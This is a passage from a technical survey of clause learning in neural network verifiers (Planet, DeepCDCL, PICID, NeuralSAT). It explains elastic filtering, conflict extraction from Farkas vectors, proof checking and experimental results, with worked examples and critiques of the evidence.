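1. MiniSat performs unit propagation on the clauses it has. If a clause becomes false, MiniSat analyses the conflict, learns a clause and backtracks as usual.
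2. Planet propagates bounds through the network under the current phases. If the bounds leave a neuron with only one phase, Planet passes that phase to MiniSat and returns to step 1. It also reasons backwards: if a later neuron needs a positive input and only one earlier neuron can still supply it, that neuron must be active.
3. When no more phases follow, GLPK checks whether the relaxation has a solution under the current phases.
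4. If it has none, Planet looks for a small conflict and gives MiniSat the clause. If it has one and some phases are still open, MiniSat chooses the next split. If every phase is fixed, the linear program describes the network exactly, so its solution is a real violation and the answer is SAT.

The order saves time because step 2 runs in time proportional to the size of the network and is much faster than solving a linear program. Ehlers compares it to unit propagation.

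Planet also learns from the checks in step 3 that succeed. It has GLPK minimize the sum of the undecided ReLUs' outputs. In the resulting solution, many neurons already satisfy $h = \max(0, z)$. Planet stores their phases as a combination known to be feasible, and it can skip the linear program if MiniSat later chooses phases from that combination.

If the smallest possible sum is above zero, the undecided neurons cannot all be inactive. Planet then adds a clause requiring that at least one current phase be different or at least one undecided neuron be active. Unlike the clause from a failed path, this one can affect the current subproblem, which is still open. But it contains every current phase and every undecided neuron, so unit propagation can use it there only when all but one of those neurons are inactive.

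### Elastic filtering finds the phases that matter

When the linear program in step 3 has no solution, Planet could record all the current phases as the conflict. Ehlers observed that the cause often involves relatively few neurons, and used elastic filtering to find them, a method Chinneck and Dravnieks published in 1991 for finding errors in large linear programs.

The method relaxes each phase constraint by an adjustable amount and measures how much relaxation the problem needs. Each phase in the failed subproblem gets a slack variable $s_i \ge 0$. For an inactive neuron, the constraints $z_i \le 0$ and $h_i = 0$ become $z_i \le s_i$ and $h_i \le s_i$. For an active neuron, $h_i \le z_i$ becomes $h_i \le z_i + s_i$. The input region, the triangles and the property stay strict. The algorithm is then:

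1. Minimise a weighted sum of the slack variables that are still free.
2. If the linear program has a solution, find the neuron with the largest slack. Set its slack to zero permanently, add its phase to the conflict and return to step 1.
3. If the linear program has no solution, stop. The phases collected so far are the conflict.

The loop always ends because each round makes one more phase constraint strict. There is always a positive slack to choose, since a solution with every slack at zero would satisfy all the phase constraints at once, and the subproblem was infeasible.

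In the small network with its original triangles, suppose MiniSat has chosen the first neuron active and the second inactive. A violation requires $h_1 + h_2 \ge 2.5$. Since $h_1$ is at most 2, $h_2$ must be at least 0.5, which requires $s_2 \ge 0.5$. The input $(1,1)$ allows $s_2 = 0.5$ with $s_1 = 0$, so the smallest possible value of $s_1 + s_2$ is 0.5, all from $s_2$. The algorithm then sets $s_2 = 0$ and solves again. This forces $h_2 = 0$, so $h_1$ would have to reach 2.5, and there is no solution. The conflict is "second neuron inactive", and the shortened clause is $r_2$, the same clause found by inspection in the earlier example.

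This took two linear programs. In general, a conflict with $m$ phases takes $m + 1$ in addition to the check that detected the failure: one for each phase the algorithm adds, and a last one that has no solution. The method is slowest on long conflicts, which prune the least. Removing phases one at a time to see which are necessary would take about one linear program for every phase on the path, however small the conflict is. For a conflict with 3 phases on a path of 40, that is about 40 linear programs instead of 4.

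Elastic filtering doesn't guarantee the smallest conflict. A phase that the algorithm makes strict early stays in the conflict even if the phases made strict later are contradictory without it. The filter also adds extra phases when the triangle relaxation is too loose to show that a few are enough to rule out a violation in the real network.

Ehlers reports that the clauses were much shorter with elastic filtering than without it, but gives no lengths. SMT solvers such as Yices find the conflicting constraints with less computation, but Ehlers suspected that their method suits networks less well because so many constraints in the relaxation have nothing to do with the chosen phases. Ehlers based this on Yices performing worse than Planet, which could have other causes. Isac and colleagues later criticised Planet's method for solving linear programs repeatedly.

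### Planet's experiments

The 500 collision queries came from a network with 40 linear neurons, a max-pooling layer and 21 ReLUs. For 100 traffic situations, Ehlers searched for the largest change to the inputs that did not change the network's prediction. Each query could run for up to one hour on a laptop processor.

Yices and Gurobi were both impractical without the added linear constraints. With them, Yices was still slower than Planet, but Gurobi was a little faster than Planet on most queries. Ehlers points out that Gurobi is a highly optimised commercial product, while Planet spends most of its time in GLPK, a slower linear programming solver. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of Planet's learned clauses, but it shows that the linear relaxation made a large difference to both general solvers without those clauses.

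Ehlers also verified a classifier for handwritten digits with 1,341 neurons and $2^{162}$ combinations of phases. The results varied greatly with small changes to the query:

| Query | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an image that scores at least 20 points higher as a "2" than as any other digit? | SAT | 4 min 25 s |
| The same with 30 points | SAT | 32 min 35 s |
| The same with 35 points | none | stopped after 4 hours |
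| The same with 50 points | UNSAT | 4 min 41 s |
| Can a given "3" become a "4" if each pixel changes by up to 8%? | UNSAT | 1 min 47 s |
| The same with 12% | none | stopped after 4 hours |

In the last query, Planet learned long conflict clauses, according to its log, which Ehlers took as a sign that the problem was hard. A larger input region leaves more neurons unstable, so plausibly more phases must be fixed before the linear program becomes infeasible. If so, elastic filtering stops shortening clauses on the queries that need the most search.

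Ehlers instead let the noise differ by at most 5% between neighbouring pixels, which allows large smudges but no sharp edges. With this restriction, Planet proved in about nine minutes that the network never classifies the noisy "3" as a "4". Ehlers did not run Planet with clause learning switched off on any of these queries.

### DeepCDCL moved the filtering to other threads

Seven years later, *DeepCDCL* used Planet's idea again with a stronger verifier for the arithmetic. The paper criticises Planet for choosing splits based on the SAT problem, with little regard for the network, and for making too little use of how each split changes the bounds. It also argues that the traditional SAT framework is badly suited to parallel solving.

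The program has two groups of threads. In the first, each thread searches for a violation with Z3 and Marabou. In the second, each thread analyses failed paths. They communicate through two shared stores, one for failed paths and one for learned clauses. A search thread repeats these steps:

1. It collects any new clauses from the shared clause pool and performs unit propagation.
2. If a clause becomes false, it works out how far to backtrack and does so.
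3. Otherwise, it computes bounds and, if they are too loose, solves a linear program.
4. If the subproblem is UNSAT, it puts the path into the store of failed paths and backtracks.
5. If not, it searches nearby for a real violation. If it finds none, it splits on another neuron.

The analysis threads take failed paths from the store and apply elastic filtering, using Gurobi to solve the linear programs. In the paper's tests the filtering often took a lot of time, but the search never has to wait for it because it runs in separate threads. The search threads share the pool, so a conflict found by one can prune the work of all the others.

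The disadvantage is that the clauses arrive late. Some are useful only near the failed path, and a search thread may have finished with that part of the tree before they reach the pool. The analysis threads also process only the most recent failed path, so the program never shortens the conflicts from many other paths. This keeps the clauses relevant to the current position of the search but loses some that might have been useful elsewhere.

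DeepCDCL also had to handle refutations that the filter could not reproduce. Marabou tightens the bounds after every split, so it may refute a subproblem using narrower triangles than those at the start. The filter works from the initial constraints, so its linear program may still have a solution even with every phase on the path made strict. Ordinary elastic filtering would reveal this only after fixing the slack variables one by one, without finding a conflict.

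The program therefore imposes all the phases first and stops immediately if the linear program has a solution. Otherwise, it uses binary search to look for the conflict. The paper describes this search only briefly. One way would be to rank the phases by slack and repeatedly halve the list to find the shortest initial part that is infeasible. For a path with 32 phases, this would require solving about five or six more linear programs, compared with up to 33 for ordinary elastic filtering.

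### DeepCDCL's results

The baseline for DeepCDCL was Marabou, which had come second in the 2023 verification competition. Each program ran with 20 threads, and DeepCDCL used ten of its threads for searching and ten for analysing conflicts.

On 45 ACAS Xu networks and four properties, with a 30-minute time limit, DeepCDCL solved 47 more UNSAT queries and 2 more SAT queries than Marabou. It was more than ten times as fast as Marabou on 24 queries, and 205 times as fast on one.

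The tests on handwritten digits used seven networks, ranging from ten layers of 10 neurons to six layers of 256, with a time limit of one hour. They first excluded 97 of the 567 queries because a standard attack quickly found a violation in each. DeepCDCL solved 4 more UNSAT queries than Marabou but 6 fewer SAT queries, although it solved 3 SAT queries that Marabou could not. It was at least 25% faster than Marabou on 75 queries and 1,478 times as fast on one.

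The DeepCDCL paper attributes the tool's weaker SAT results to how its threads search. Marabou's threads spread out over the tree, so one of them may find a violation early. A DeepCDCL thread that enters a part of the tree without violations stays there until it has proved that part UNSAT. DeepCDCL also uses half its threads for analysis, which leaves fewer to look for violations and may weaken the SAT results further.

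A case study shows learned clauses working very well. The network has two layers of 256 neurons, and the query allows each pixel to change by up to 0.05. Write $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the active phases of three neurons:

- DeepCDCL finds that $a$ alone is a conflict, so the first neuron must be inactive.
- It finds the conflict $\neg a, b$, so the second neuron must be inactive too. It jumps back towards the root and adds this phase there.
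- With that phase in place, the constraints rule out $c$.
- It finds the conflict $\neg a, \neg c$. Since both phases are already forced, the whole query is UNSAT.

DeepCDCL visited 17 states and refuted 5 paths, while Marabou visited 179 states and refuted 90 paths. A binary tree with 90 leaves has exactly 179 nodes, so Marabou must have refuted every leaf separately, with no pruning between branches. The states that DeepCDCL visited form part of Marabou's tree, so the difference doesn't come from a completely different choice of splits. This makes the case study better evidence for clause learning than the running times are. But it is a single query, chosen to illustrate the method, and its radius is 0.05, while the benchmark used 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. Conflicts that involve the phases of only one or two of the 512 neurons are also close to the best case for a verifier, and the paper doesn't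 report how long the clauses usually were.

The overall results are harder to interpret because DeepCDCL also changed other parts of Marabou. It removed data structures that slowed down backtracking, which could make each state faster to process without reducing the number of states. That change alone might explain many of the 25% improvements.

DeepCDCL also divides the input region into smaller boxes before searching over phases, up to a fixed number of divisions. According to the paper, this can speed up verification significantly, especially when the network has few inputs. DeepCDCL gained 47 UNSAT queries on the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, and 4 on the digit networks, which have 784. Input partitioning would produce this pattern even if the learned clauses had no effect. The pattern might also have other causes, such as shorter conflicts in the smaller ACAS Xu networks.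 The paper reports no run with the clause pool switched off, which would have separated these effects.

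## Can a proof of infeasibility yield short clauses cheaply?

Planet and DeepCDCL search for the cause of a conflict by solving more linear programs after the infeasible one. But a solver that finds a linear program infeasible already has a Farkas vector, a set of multipliers that combine the constraints into an evident contradiction. Any constraint whose multiplier is zero isn't needed for the contradiction.

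Omri Isac, Idan Refaeli, Haoze Wu, Clark Barrett and Guy Katz built a clause-learning verifier on this idea. They released a first version in March 2025 and a revised version, called PICID, in February 2026. It derives its clauses from the same multipliers that an independent program can use to check its UNSAT answers.

### Reading a conflict from the multipliers

Marabou stores a subproblem as a vector $v$ of variables, which includes the network's inputs and outputs and each neuron's $z$ and $h$. The variables must satisfy a system of linear equations $Av = 0$ and lie between lower bounds $l$ and upper bounds $u$. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, adapted a classical result, the Farkas lemma, to this format. The constraints have no solution exactly when there is a vector $w$ such that, writing $w^{\mathsf T}Av$ as $\sum_i c_i v_i$,

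$$\sum_{c_i>0} c_i\,u_i \;+\; \sum_{c_i<0} c_i\,l_i \;<\; 0.$$

Such a vector proves infeasibility. Any solution satisfies all the equations, so it makes $\sum_i c_i v_i$ equal to 0. The left side of the inequality is the largest value this sum can take within the bounds, so if it is negative, the sum can never be 0. The lemma guarantees that every infeasible system has such a vector, and the linear programming solver can construct one as it runs.

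In this format, a case split changes only bounds. Marabou adds a variable $a = h - z$ for each neuron, which is never negative. The active phase means $z \ge 0$ and $a \le 0$, and the inactive phase means $z \le 0$ and $h \le 0$. The contradiction uses the upper bound of a variable with a positive coefficient, the lower bound of one with a negative coefficient, and neither bound of one with coefficient 0. So PICID includes a phase in the conflict only if the contradiction uses one of its bounds. If a verifier instead encodes the active phase as an equation $h = z$, the phase belongs to the conflict when that equation has a nonzero multiplier.

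The rule works on the small network from the earlier sections, where $y = h_1 + h_2$ and the query asks whether $y$ can reach 2.5. Suppose the first neuron is active and the second inactive. Take the equation $h_1 + h_2 - y = 0$ with multiplier 1 and ignore all the others. The largest possible value of the left side is

$$2 + 0 - 2.5 = -0.5.$$

The bound $h_1 \le 2$ held before any split, and $h_2 \le 0$ came from making the second neuron inactive. The conflict is therefore "second neuron inactive", and the clause is $r_2$. Elastic filtering needed two more linear programs to find this clause. Here the verifier only had to read off the coefficients, which takes one vector-matrix multiplication.

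However, a subproblem can have several Farkas vectors, and they can give different clauses. Subtract the equation $h_1 - z_1 - a_1 = 0$ from the one above. The result is $z_1 + a_1 + h_2 - y = 0$, and the largest value of its left side is

$$2 + 0 + 0 - 2.5 = -0.5.$$

This proof is equally valid, but it uses $a_1 \le 0$, which holds only because the first neuron is active, so the clause becomes $\neg r_1 \lor r_2$, the negation of the full path. The Farkas lemma doesn't determine which vector the solver finds. The clause is always sound, but its length depends partly on which contradiction the solver reaches.

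### A used bound is not always a needed one

Isac and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output:

$$z_1 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad z_2 = -2h_1, \qquad z_3 = h_1, \qquad y = h_2 + 2h_3.$$

Both inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the query is whether $y$ can be −1 or less. It can't, because $y$ is a sum of ReLU outputs with positive weights. For simplicity, every other variable lies between −1 and 1 unless a tighter bound is known.

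Suppose the SAT solver has made the second and third neurons inactive. Write the four equations above in the form "expression = 0", as $x_1 - x_2 - z_1$, $2h_1 + z_2$, $h_1 - z_3$ and $h_2 + 2h_3 - y$. The multipliers $w = [0, 0, -1, -2]$ combine them into

$$-h_1 + z_3 - 2h_2 - 4h_3 + 2y = 0.$$

| Term | Bound it uses | Where the bound comes from | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-h_1$ | $h_1 \ge 0$ | true of every ReLU | 0 |
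| $z_3$ | $z_3 \le 0$ | third neuron inactive | 0 |
| $-2h_2$ | $h_2 \ge 0$ | true of every ReLU | 0 |
| $-4h_3$ | $h_3 \ge 0$ | true of every ReLU | 0 |
| $2y$ | $y \le -1$ | the query | −2 |

The left side is at most −2, so it can't be 0. Only one of the bounds comes from a split, so the proof shortens the full-path clause $r_2 \lor r_3$ to $r_3$.

But even $r_3$ is longer than necessary. Without the split on the third neuron, its input can be as large as 1, but the left side is still at most −1. Because this is negative, the same multipliers prove the whole query UNSAT without any splits. A nonzero coefficient shows that a proof used a bound, but the proof may still hold with a looser one.

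### Tracing derived bounds back to splits

So far, every bound has come directly from the query, from a split, or from the fact that ReLU outputs are never negative. But most bounds in a large search come from earlier deductions. For example, if a neuron's output is at most 5, its input is also at most 5, so a previous upper bound of 7 on the input can be tightened to 5. Marabou stores each such deduction as a *bound-tightening lemma*, which consists of the bound it started from, the bound it derived, and a vector of multipliers that proves the starting bound.

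To find the conflict, PICID has to trace these lemmas back. Suppose the SAT solver has made neuron 4 inactive and neuron 5 active, and a later neuron has the input

$$z_9 = 3h_4 - h_5 - 1.$$

Since $h_4 \le 0$ and $h_5 \ge 0$, $z_9$ is at most −1. Neuron 9 is therefore inactive, and the verifier records the lemma $h_9 \le 0$. Many steps later, it finds a contradiction that uses this lemma. Tracing the lemma back leads to $z_9 \le -1$, and from there to $h_4 \le 0$ and $h_5 \ge 0$. The bound $h_4 \le 0$ comes from the split on neuron 4, so the conflict includes neuron 4. It leaves out neuron 5, because $h_5 \ge 0$ holds in both of that neuron's phases, and neuron 9, because the verifier never chose its phase.

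In general, PICID starts from the final contradiction and repeats this step for every lemma it reaches, until only phases set by the SAT solver and initial bounds remain. The verifier numbers lemmas in the order it derives them, and each lemma can depend only on earlier ones, so the trace always ends. The verifier also records which lemma or split produced each bound.

PICID adapts this procedure from work on making proofs smaller. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, first trace which lemmas a refutation used and delete the others. They then look for used lemmas that the refutation could do without. Let $\Delta$ be the negative number that the contradiction reaches. If an upper bound $u_j$ comes from a lemma and its original value was $u_j^{\text{input}}$, its contribution is

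$$c_j\,(u_j - u_j^{\text{input}}),$$

which is never positive. Dropping the lemma raises the total by the size of this contribution. The algorithm sorts the lemmas from the smallest contribution to the largest and drops them in that order for as long as the total stays negative. For a fixed vector of multipliers, this removes as many lemmas as possible.

In the example with three neurons, $\Delta$ was −2. If $z_3 \le 0$ had come from a lemma, its contribution would have been $0 - 1 = -1$, so the algorithm would have dropped it. But PICID's clause algorithm trims only lemmas. It adds every split with a nonzero coefficient to the clause, so it would keep the unnecessary literal $r_3$. Trimming lemmas can still shorten a clause, because PICID doesn't trace a dropped lemma back to the splits it depends on.

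Isac and colleagues measured the size of proofs in Marabou and how both steps affect its verification time. The table gives the average number of proof vectors (one for each lemma and each failed subproblem) and the change in average verification time.

| Benchmark | No analysis | After tracing | After tracing and trimming | Extra time for tracing | Extra time for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
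| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 59,231 | 52,890 | 12.8% | 10.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 49,202 | 15,200 | 8,820 | −1.2% | 23.9% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 11,982 | 8,017 | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| Text classification | 55,067 | 17,136 | 10,119 | 0.3% | 1.7% |

On ACAS Xu, about four in five proof vectors were irrelevant to every refutation. Tracing took little extra time, and it saved memory because Marabou could delete unused lemmas during the search. With a 16 GB limit, Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 queries without tracing and on none with it. It also proved 107 queries UNSAT with tracing, up from 82.

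These numbers don't measure the length of the resulting clauses, because a refutation may use very few lemmas and still depend on every split on the path. The percentages also leave out the overhead of producing proofs, since the baseline already stored a proof vector for each lemma.

### The alternatives solve more linear programs

A verifier can compute an *irreducible infeasible subsystem* to get a conflict with no unnecessary phases. Such a subsystem is an infeasible set of constraints that becomes feasible if any one is removed. Gurobi has a function for computing one. Isac and colleagues note that methods for finding these subsystems typically call a linear programming solver repeatedly, which can be slow.

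Ulrich Junker's QuickXplain reduces the number of checks. It divides the constraints in half and discards a whole half whenever the remaining constraints are already infeasible. For a conflict of 3 phases on a path of 40, QuickXplain needs at most about 28 checks, compared with 40 if the verifier tests one phase at a time. It saves the most checks when the conflict is small. But each check requires solving another linear program, while tracing needs only vectors the verifier has already stored.

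Even an irreducible subsystem may not be the smallest conflict. If one contradiction uses phases 1 and 2, and another uses phases 3, 4 and 5, both can be irreducible. Trimming is more limited because it can't switch to another contradiction. In the small network, the contradiction from the second Farkas vector depended on $a_1 \le 0$. Without that bound, $a_1$ could be as large as 4 and the contradiction would disappear. PICID would therefore keep the first neuron in the clause however carefully it trimmed that vector, even though another vector doesn't use that neuron. Isac and colleagues suggest changing the multipliers as future work.

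### How the clauses reach the SAT solver

Marabou and CaDiCaL exchange information through the IPASIR-UP interface throughout the search:

1. CaDiCaL tells PICID which phases it has set. PICID changes the corresponding bounds in Marabou, which may tighten other bounds.
2. CaDiCaL asks whether any more phases follow. Marabou looks for neurons whose bounds now allow only one phase and returns those phases one at a time.
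3. If Marabou finds a contradiction, PICID traces it and sends CaDiCaL the conflict clause. CaDiCaL analyses the clause and backtracks, and PICID restores Marabou's earlier state.
4. If there is no contradiction and nothing more follows, CaDiCaL asks PICID for the next split.
5. Once every phase has a value, Marabou checks whether an input exists that satisfies all the constraints. If so, the query is SAT.

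CaDiCaL can also query PICID for a *reason clause*, which explains why a phase followed. In the example with neuron 9, the clause is $r_4 \lor \neg r_9$, which means that if neuron 4 is inactive, so is neuron 9.

Reason clauses add some of the connections between neurons that are missing from a network's initial formula. For instance, if a conflict clause is $r_9 \lor \neg r_2$, CaDiCaL can resolve it with the reason clause above to get $r_4 \lor \neg r_2$.

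PICID chooses splits partly with VSIDS, a rule from the SAT solver Chaff that raises a variable's score when it appears in a conflict. Clause length therefore affects which splits PICID chooses, as well as pruning. A full-path clause can raise the score of every split on the path, while a shortened clause raises the scores of only the splits that contributed to the contradiction.

### The 2025 experiments

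The most useful test in the first version compared ways of obtaining clauses, using networks that steer a robot around obstacles. These networks are small, with nine inputs and two hidden layers of 16 neurons. The table gives the average time for UNSAT queries.

| Configuration | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Plain Marabou | 8.29 |
| With full-path clauses | 3.18 |
| With clauses from Gurobi's infeasible subsystems | 3.09 |
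| With clauses from proofs | 2.34 |

Proof-based clauses made verification about 3.5 times as fast as plain Marabou, saving 5.95 seconds. The configuration with full-path clauses, which are not shortened, was 2.6 times as fast as plain Marabou and saved 5.11 seconds.

This large first gain doesn't contradict the proof that a full-path clause prunes nothing in its own tree, because the comparison also includes the effects of VSIDS and restarts, which all three learning configurations used and plain Marabou did not. Restarts make full-path clauses useful, and VSIDS may have chosen better splits, which would reduce the search even if the clauses pruned nothing.

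Proof-based clauses reduced the time by a further 26% compared with full-path clauses. Gurobi's subsystems reduced it by only 3%, even though each phase in the conflict is necessary for that contradiction. Computing them probably took up most of the time they saved. So a quick method that sometimes keeps an unnecessary phase did better than a more thorough one. Frost and Dechter found the same with random constraint problems in 1994.

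These networks also have at most 32 unstable neurons, which limits the length of a full-path clause. Shortening clauses could help more in a larger network, where there are more splits to remove, or less if each contradiction there depends on most of the splits.

An ablation on ACAS Xu separated some of the components. The running time fell from 6,551 seconds to 2,550 before VSIDS and restarts were added, and adding them reduced it by another 14%, to 2,204. Full-path clauses can't prune anything without restarts, so the first drop must come from shortened clauses or from other differences between the two configurations. The ablation is better evidence that the clauses help than the robot results are, since branching and restarts might explain most of the gain there.

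Minimising the clauses further made the solver slower on ACAS Xu, probably because the phases that remain after tracing are the hardest to remove.

### Queries about activation patterns

The first version also tested queries about activation patterns. An activation pattern lists neurons and their phases, and these queries restrict which phases may occur together as well as the input and output values. A SAT solver is well suited to restrictions on phases because it can take a condition such as "neuron 3 or neuron 8 is active" directly as the clause $r_3 \lor r_8$ and use it for unit propagation and conflict analysis.

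Clause learning did best on the queries with added Boolean structure. In these queries, the solver starts with clauses about the phases, which it can combine with those it learns from the network. Only some verification problems have this structure. The usual query about small changes to an image restricts the inputs and outputs but not the phases.

When the input region was small, Marabou with *symbolic bound tightening* did best. This method expresses each neuron's bounds as linear functions of the inputs instead of plain numbers, so terms can cancel, as $x_2$ did in the small network. When the region is small, these bounds can fix most of the phases before the search begins. If few case splits remain, the solver has few conflicts to learn from, and clause learning is unlikely to save more work than it adds.

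The results for NeuralSAT, the other CDCL(T) verifier in this comparison, also depend on a step unrelated to clauses. Before searching, NeuralSAT runs an adversarial attack, a quick attempt to find a violating input, typically by following the network's gradients. If the attack succeeds, NeuralSAT returns SAT without any case splits, so a fast SAT answer may show only that the attack worked. NeuralSAT's UNSAT times are more informative about its search because an attack can never prove a query UNSAT.

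### The 2026 results

For the revised version, Isac and colleagues compared PICID with Marabou in proof-producing mode on four benchmarks: ACAS Xu, networks that classify handwritten digits, CERSYVE, which concerns safety certificates for control systems, and SafeNLP, which tests whether small changes to a sentence's numerical representation can change how a network classifies it. Each cell below gives Marabou's result first and PICID's second. The averages include only queries that all the methods solved.

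| Benchmark | Queries | Solved UNSAT | Average UNSAT seconds | Solved SAT | Average SAT seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 84 / 98 | 646.6 / 255.7 | 40 / 41 | 465.3 / 200.5 |
| CERSYVE | 20 | 8 / 9 | 252.8 / 90.4 | 10 / 9 | 24.9 / 5.9 |
| SafeNLP | 1,080 | 204 / 249 | 115.5 / 19.1 | 576 / 626 | 0.95 / 1.18 |
| Handwritten digits | 540 | 166 / 212 | 336.1 / 57.6 | 37 / 30 | 585.6 / 1,036.7 |

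PICID was about 2.5 to 6 times as fast on UNSAT queries and reported 106 more of them UNSAT in total. The SAT results were mixed. On the digit networks, PICID took almost twice as long as Marabou and solved seven fewer SAT queries. DeepCDCL also solved fewer SAT queries than Marabou on digit networks. A SAT query ends at the first violation, so search order can matter more than the amount of pruning.

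PICID can also divide a query among several workers, a method called split-and-conquer. This raised its speed advantage over Marabou on UNSAT queries to between 4.4 and 12.9 times. The workers did not share learned clauses, so the extra speed came from working in parallel. On the digit networks, this version solved more SAT queries (63 instead of 30) but fewer UNSAT queries (200 instead of 212). Isac and colleagues plan to let the workers share clauses.

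The baseline in these comparisons lacks some of the best available methods for computing bounds. When Marabou and PICID produce proofs, every bound must come with a proof that the checker can verify. Such proofs don't yet exist in the system for abstract interpretation, a family of methods that includes symbolic bound tightening, so neither tool uses these methods in that mode. Isac and colleagues explain that adding them would require proofs that the linear relaxations are correct.

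This makes the comparison fair between two verifiers that both produce proofs, but it doesn't show that the same clauses would speed up a verifier with tighter bounds. Tighter bounds would close many subproblems earlier and leave fewer for the clauses to prune, as in the activation-pattern queries with tight inputs. Isac and colleagues expected NeuralSAT to be faster than PICID, although technical problems kept them from generating and checking its proofs. PICID's clauses take little time to extract, but extracting them this way limits which bounding methods the verifier can use.

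### The benefit of checkable proofs

PICID was built this way partly for speed and partly so that its UNSAT answers could be checked. Verifiers are complicated programs that use floating-point arithmetic, and Isac and colleagues point out that these programs contain errors and suffer from numerical instability. Anyone can check a violating input by running it through the network, but an UNSAT answer has no comparably easy check unless the verifier also produces a proof.

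PICID writes its proofs in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers, and an independent program called Carcara checks them. Carcara confirms a contradiction just by multiplying the constraints by the given coefficients and adding them. NeuralSAT can also produce proofs, but its checker has to solve mixed-integer programs, so users must trust that solver as well. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes a related system, in which Farkas vectors and other certificates from individual subproblems yield both reusable constraints and a single proof for the entire input region.

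Without split-and-conquer, PICID reported 568 queries UNSAT. Carcara finished checking 514 of the proofs within its limits and accepted 510 in full. Of the other four, three had gaps where PICID could not justify a step, and one was invalid. On average, Carcara checked PICID's proofs between 3.3 and 4.6 times as fast as Marabou's. With split-and-conquer, checking took longer, possibly because the workers produce separate pieces of proof that may repeat the same deductions.

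On one CERSYVE query, PICID wrongly answered UNSAT although Marabou had found a violation. The gaps in PICID's proof were useful here because they were at the parts of the search space where the error could lie.

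## Do learned clauses help when the search starts afresh?

PICID's shortened clauses can prune the search tree in which it learned them, but a clause built from every split on a path can prune only a later tree. NeuralSAT creates later trees by restarting its search, and Elsaleh and colleagues reuse conflicts in new queries about the same network.

### How NeuralSAT searches

Duong and colleagues describe NeuralSAT's search as a loop with these steps:

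1. NeuralSAT performs unit propagation on the clauses it has learned.
2. The theory solver builds a linear program from the query and the phases fixed so far, leaving out the ReLU constraints of all other neurons. If the program has no solution, there is a conflict.
3. If it has a solution and every phase is fixed, the answer is SAT. Otherwise, the theory solver uses the linear program to narrow the range of each input, and runs bound propagation on the narrower ranges. If the output bounds exclude a violation, there is a conflict.
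4. If the subproblem is still open, the theory solver goes through the bounds of all hidden neurons and fixes the phase of any neuron that has only one left. This is called theory propagation.
5. NeuralSAT chooses the next split. It quickly estimates how much each possible split would tighten the output bounds and picks one of the best.

After a conflict, NeuralSAT learns a clause and backtracks. For bound propagation, it uses a library from the team behind α,β-CROWN.

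Developers of SMT solvers usually advise against checking every variable during theory propagation because it takes too long. In NeuralSAT, this check adds only about 4% to the running time on average, since bound propagation has already computed the bounds of all hidden neurons.

Unlike PICID's VSIDS rule, NeuralSAT's rule for choosing splits ignores the learned clauses, so they can help only by pruning.

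### An example with two neurons

Duong and colleagues trace the loop on a network with two inputs and two ReLU neurons:

$$z_1 = -0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 + 1, \qquad z_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 1, \qquad y = h_2 - h_1 - 1.$$

The query is whether $y$ can exceed 0 when $x_1$ lies between −1 and 1 and $x_2$ between −2 and 2. NeuralSAT needs four iterations.

In **iteration 1**, no phase is fixed. The output $h_2$ is at most 2 and $h_1$ is at least 0, so $y \le 2 - 0 - 1 = 1$. A violation is still possible. NeuralSAT makes the second neuron inactive.

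In iteration 2, $h_2 = 0$, so $y \le -1$, which is a conflict. NeuralSAT learns the clause $r_2$ and returns to the top of the tree.

**Iteration 3.** Unit propagation makes the second neuron active, which means $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$. Since $x_1$ is at most 1, $x_2$ must be at least 0. With this narrower range, $z_1$ is at least $-0.5 + 0 + 1 = 0.5$, so theory propagation fixes the first neuron as active. The output bound falls to $2 - 0.5 - 1 = 0.5$, which still allows a violation.

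**Iteration 4.** Both neurons are active, so $y = 1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 - 3$, which is at most −0.5, and this is another conflict. NeuralSAT never split on the first neuron, so the conflict depends only on the second neuron's phase, and the new clause is $\neg r_2$. This clause contradicts $r_2$ and no split is left to undo, so the answer is UNSAT.

Theory propagation saved a split here. Clause learning didn't save any work, because the clause $r_2$ reverses the only split on the path, and ordinary backtracking would have tried the other phase of the second neuron next anyway.

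### NeuralSAT's clauses list the splits on the path

If unit propagation causes a conflict, NeuralSAT can analyse it as a SAT solver would. But at least at first, most conflicts have to come from the arithmetic, and for these the theory solver returns only "false". Its pseudocode doesn't identify which ReLU phases the linear program or the bounds needed to derive the conflict.

Without that information, a clause is certain to be correct only if it covers every split on the path, though it can leave out phases that followed from the splits, as in iteration 4. So NeuralSAT learns full-path clauses from its theory solver's conflicts. The linear programming solver could supply a Farkas vector when step 2 fails, but Duong and colleagues don't describe using one.

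Conflict analysis can shorten some of these clauses by merging them with earlier ones, which can matter after a restart. As shown earlier, merging the clauses from the paths $a, b$ and $a, \neg b, c$ gives $\neg a \lor \neg c$. If the next tree starts with $c$, the merged clause forces $\neg a$, while neither original clause forces anything yet.

Duong and colleagues argue that the clauses prune a great deal. A clause with $c$ literals in a network with $n$ neurons rules out $2^{n-c}$ combinations of phases. In their largest network, with 62,464 neurons, the average clause had 16 literals, and a clause of that length rules out about $2^{62{,}448}$ combinations.

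That number is huge because the network is huge. It is $1/2^{16}$ of all combinations, or 1 in 65,536, for a network of any size. A verifier that learns nothing also rules out $2^{n-16}$ combinations whenever it closes a subproblem 16 splits deep, so the count doesn't measure what NeuralSAT gains by recording the failure.

### The 53% gain comes from adding restarts

Duong and colleagues report that clause learning and restarts together let NeuralSAT verify 53% more problems on a difficult benchmark. To build the benchmark, they varied one image classifier's architecture to get 42 networks and combined these with 39 robustness properties. They then removed every problem that α,β-CROWN and another verifier, MN-BaB, could solve within 20 seconds. This left 60 problems, all UNSAT, each with a 30-minute time limit.

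They compared two versions of NeuralSAT on these problems:

| Clause learning | Restarts | Problems verified, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | 58 |
| on | off | 38 |
| off | on | not tested |
| off | off | not tested |

The 53% is the 20 extra problems divided by 38. Both versions learn clauses, so the experiment measures the effect of adding restarts.

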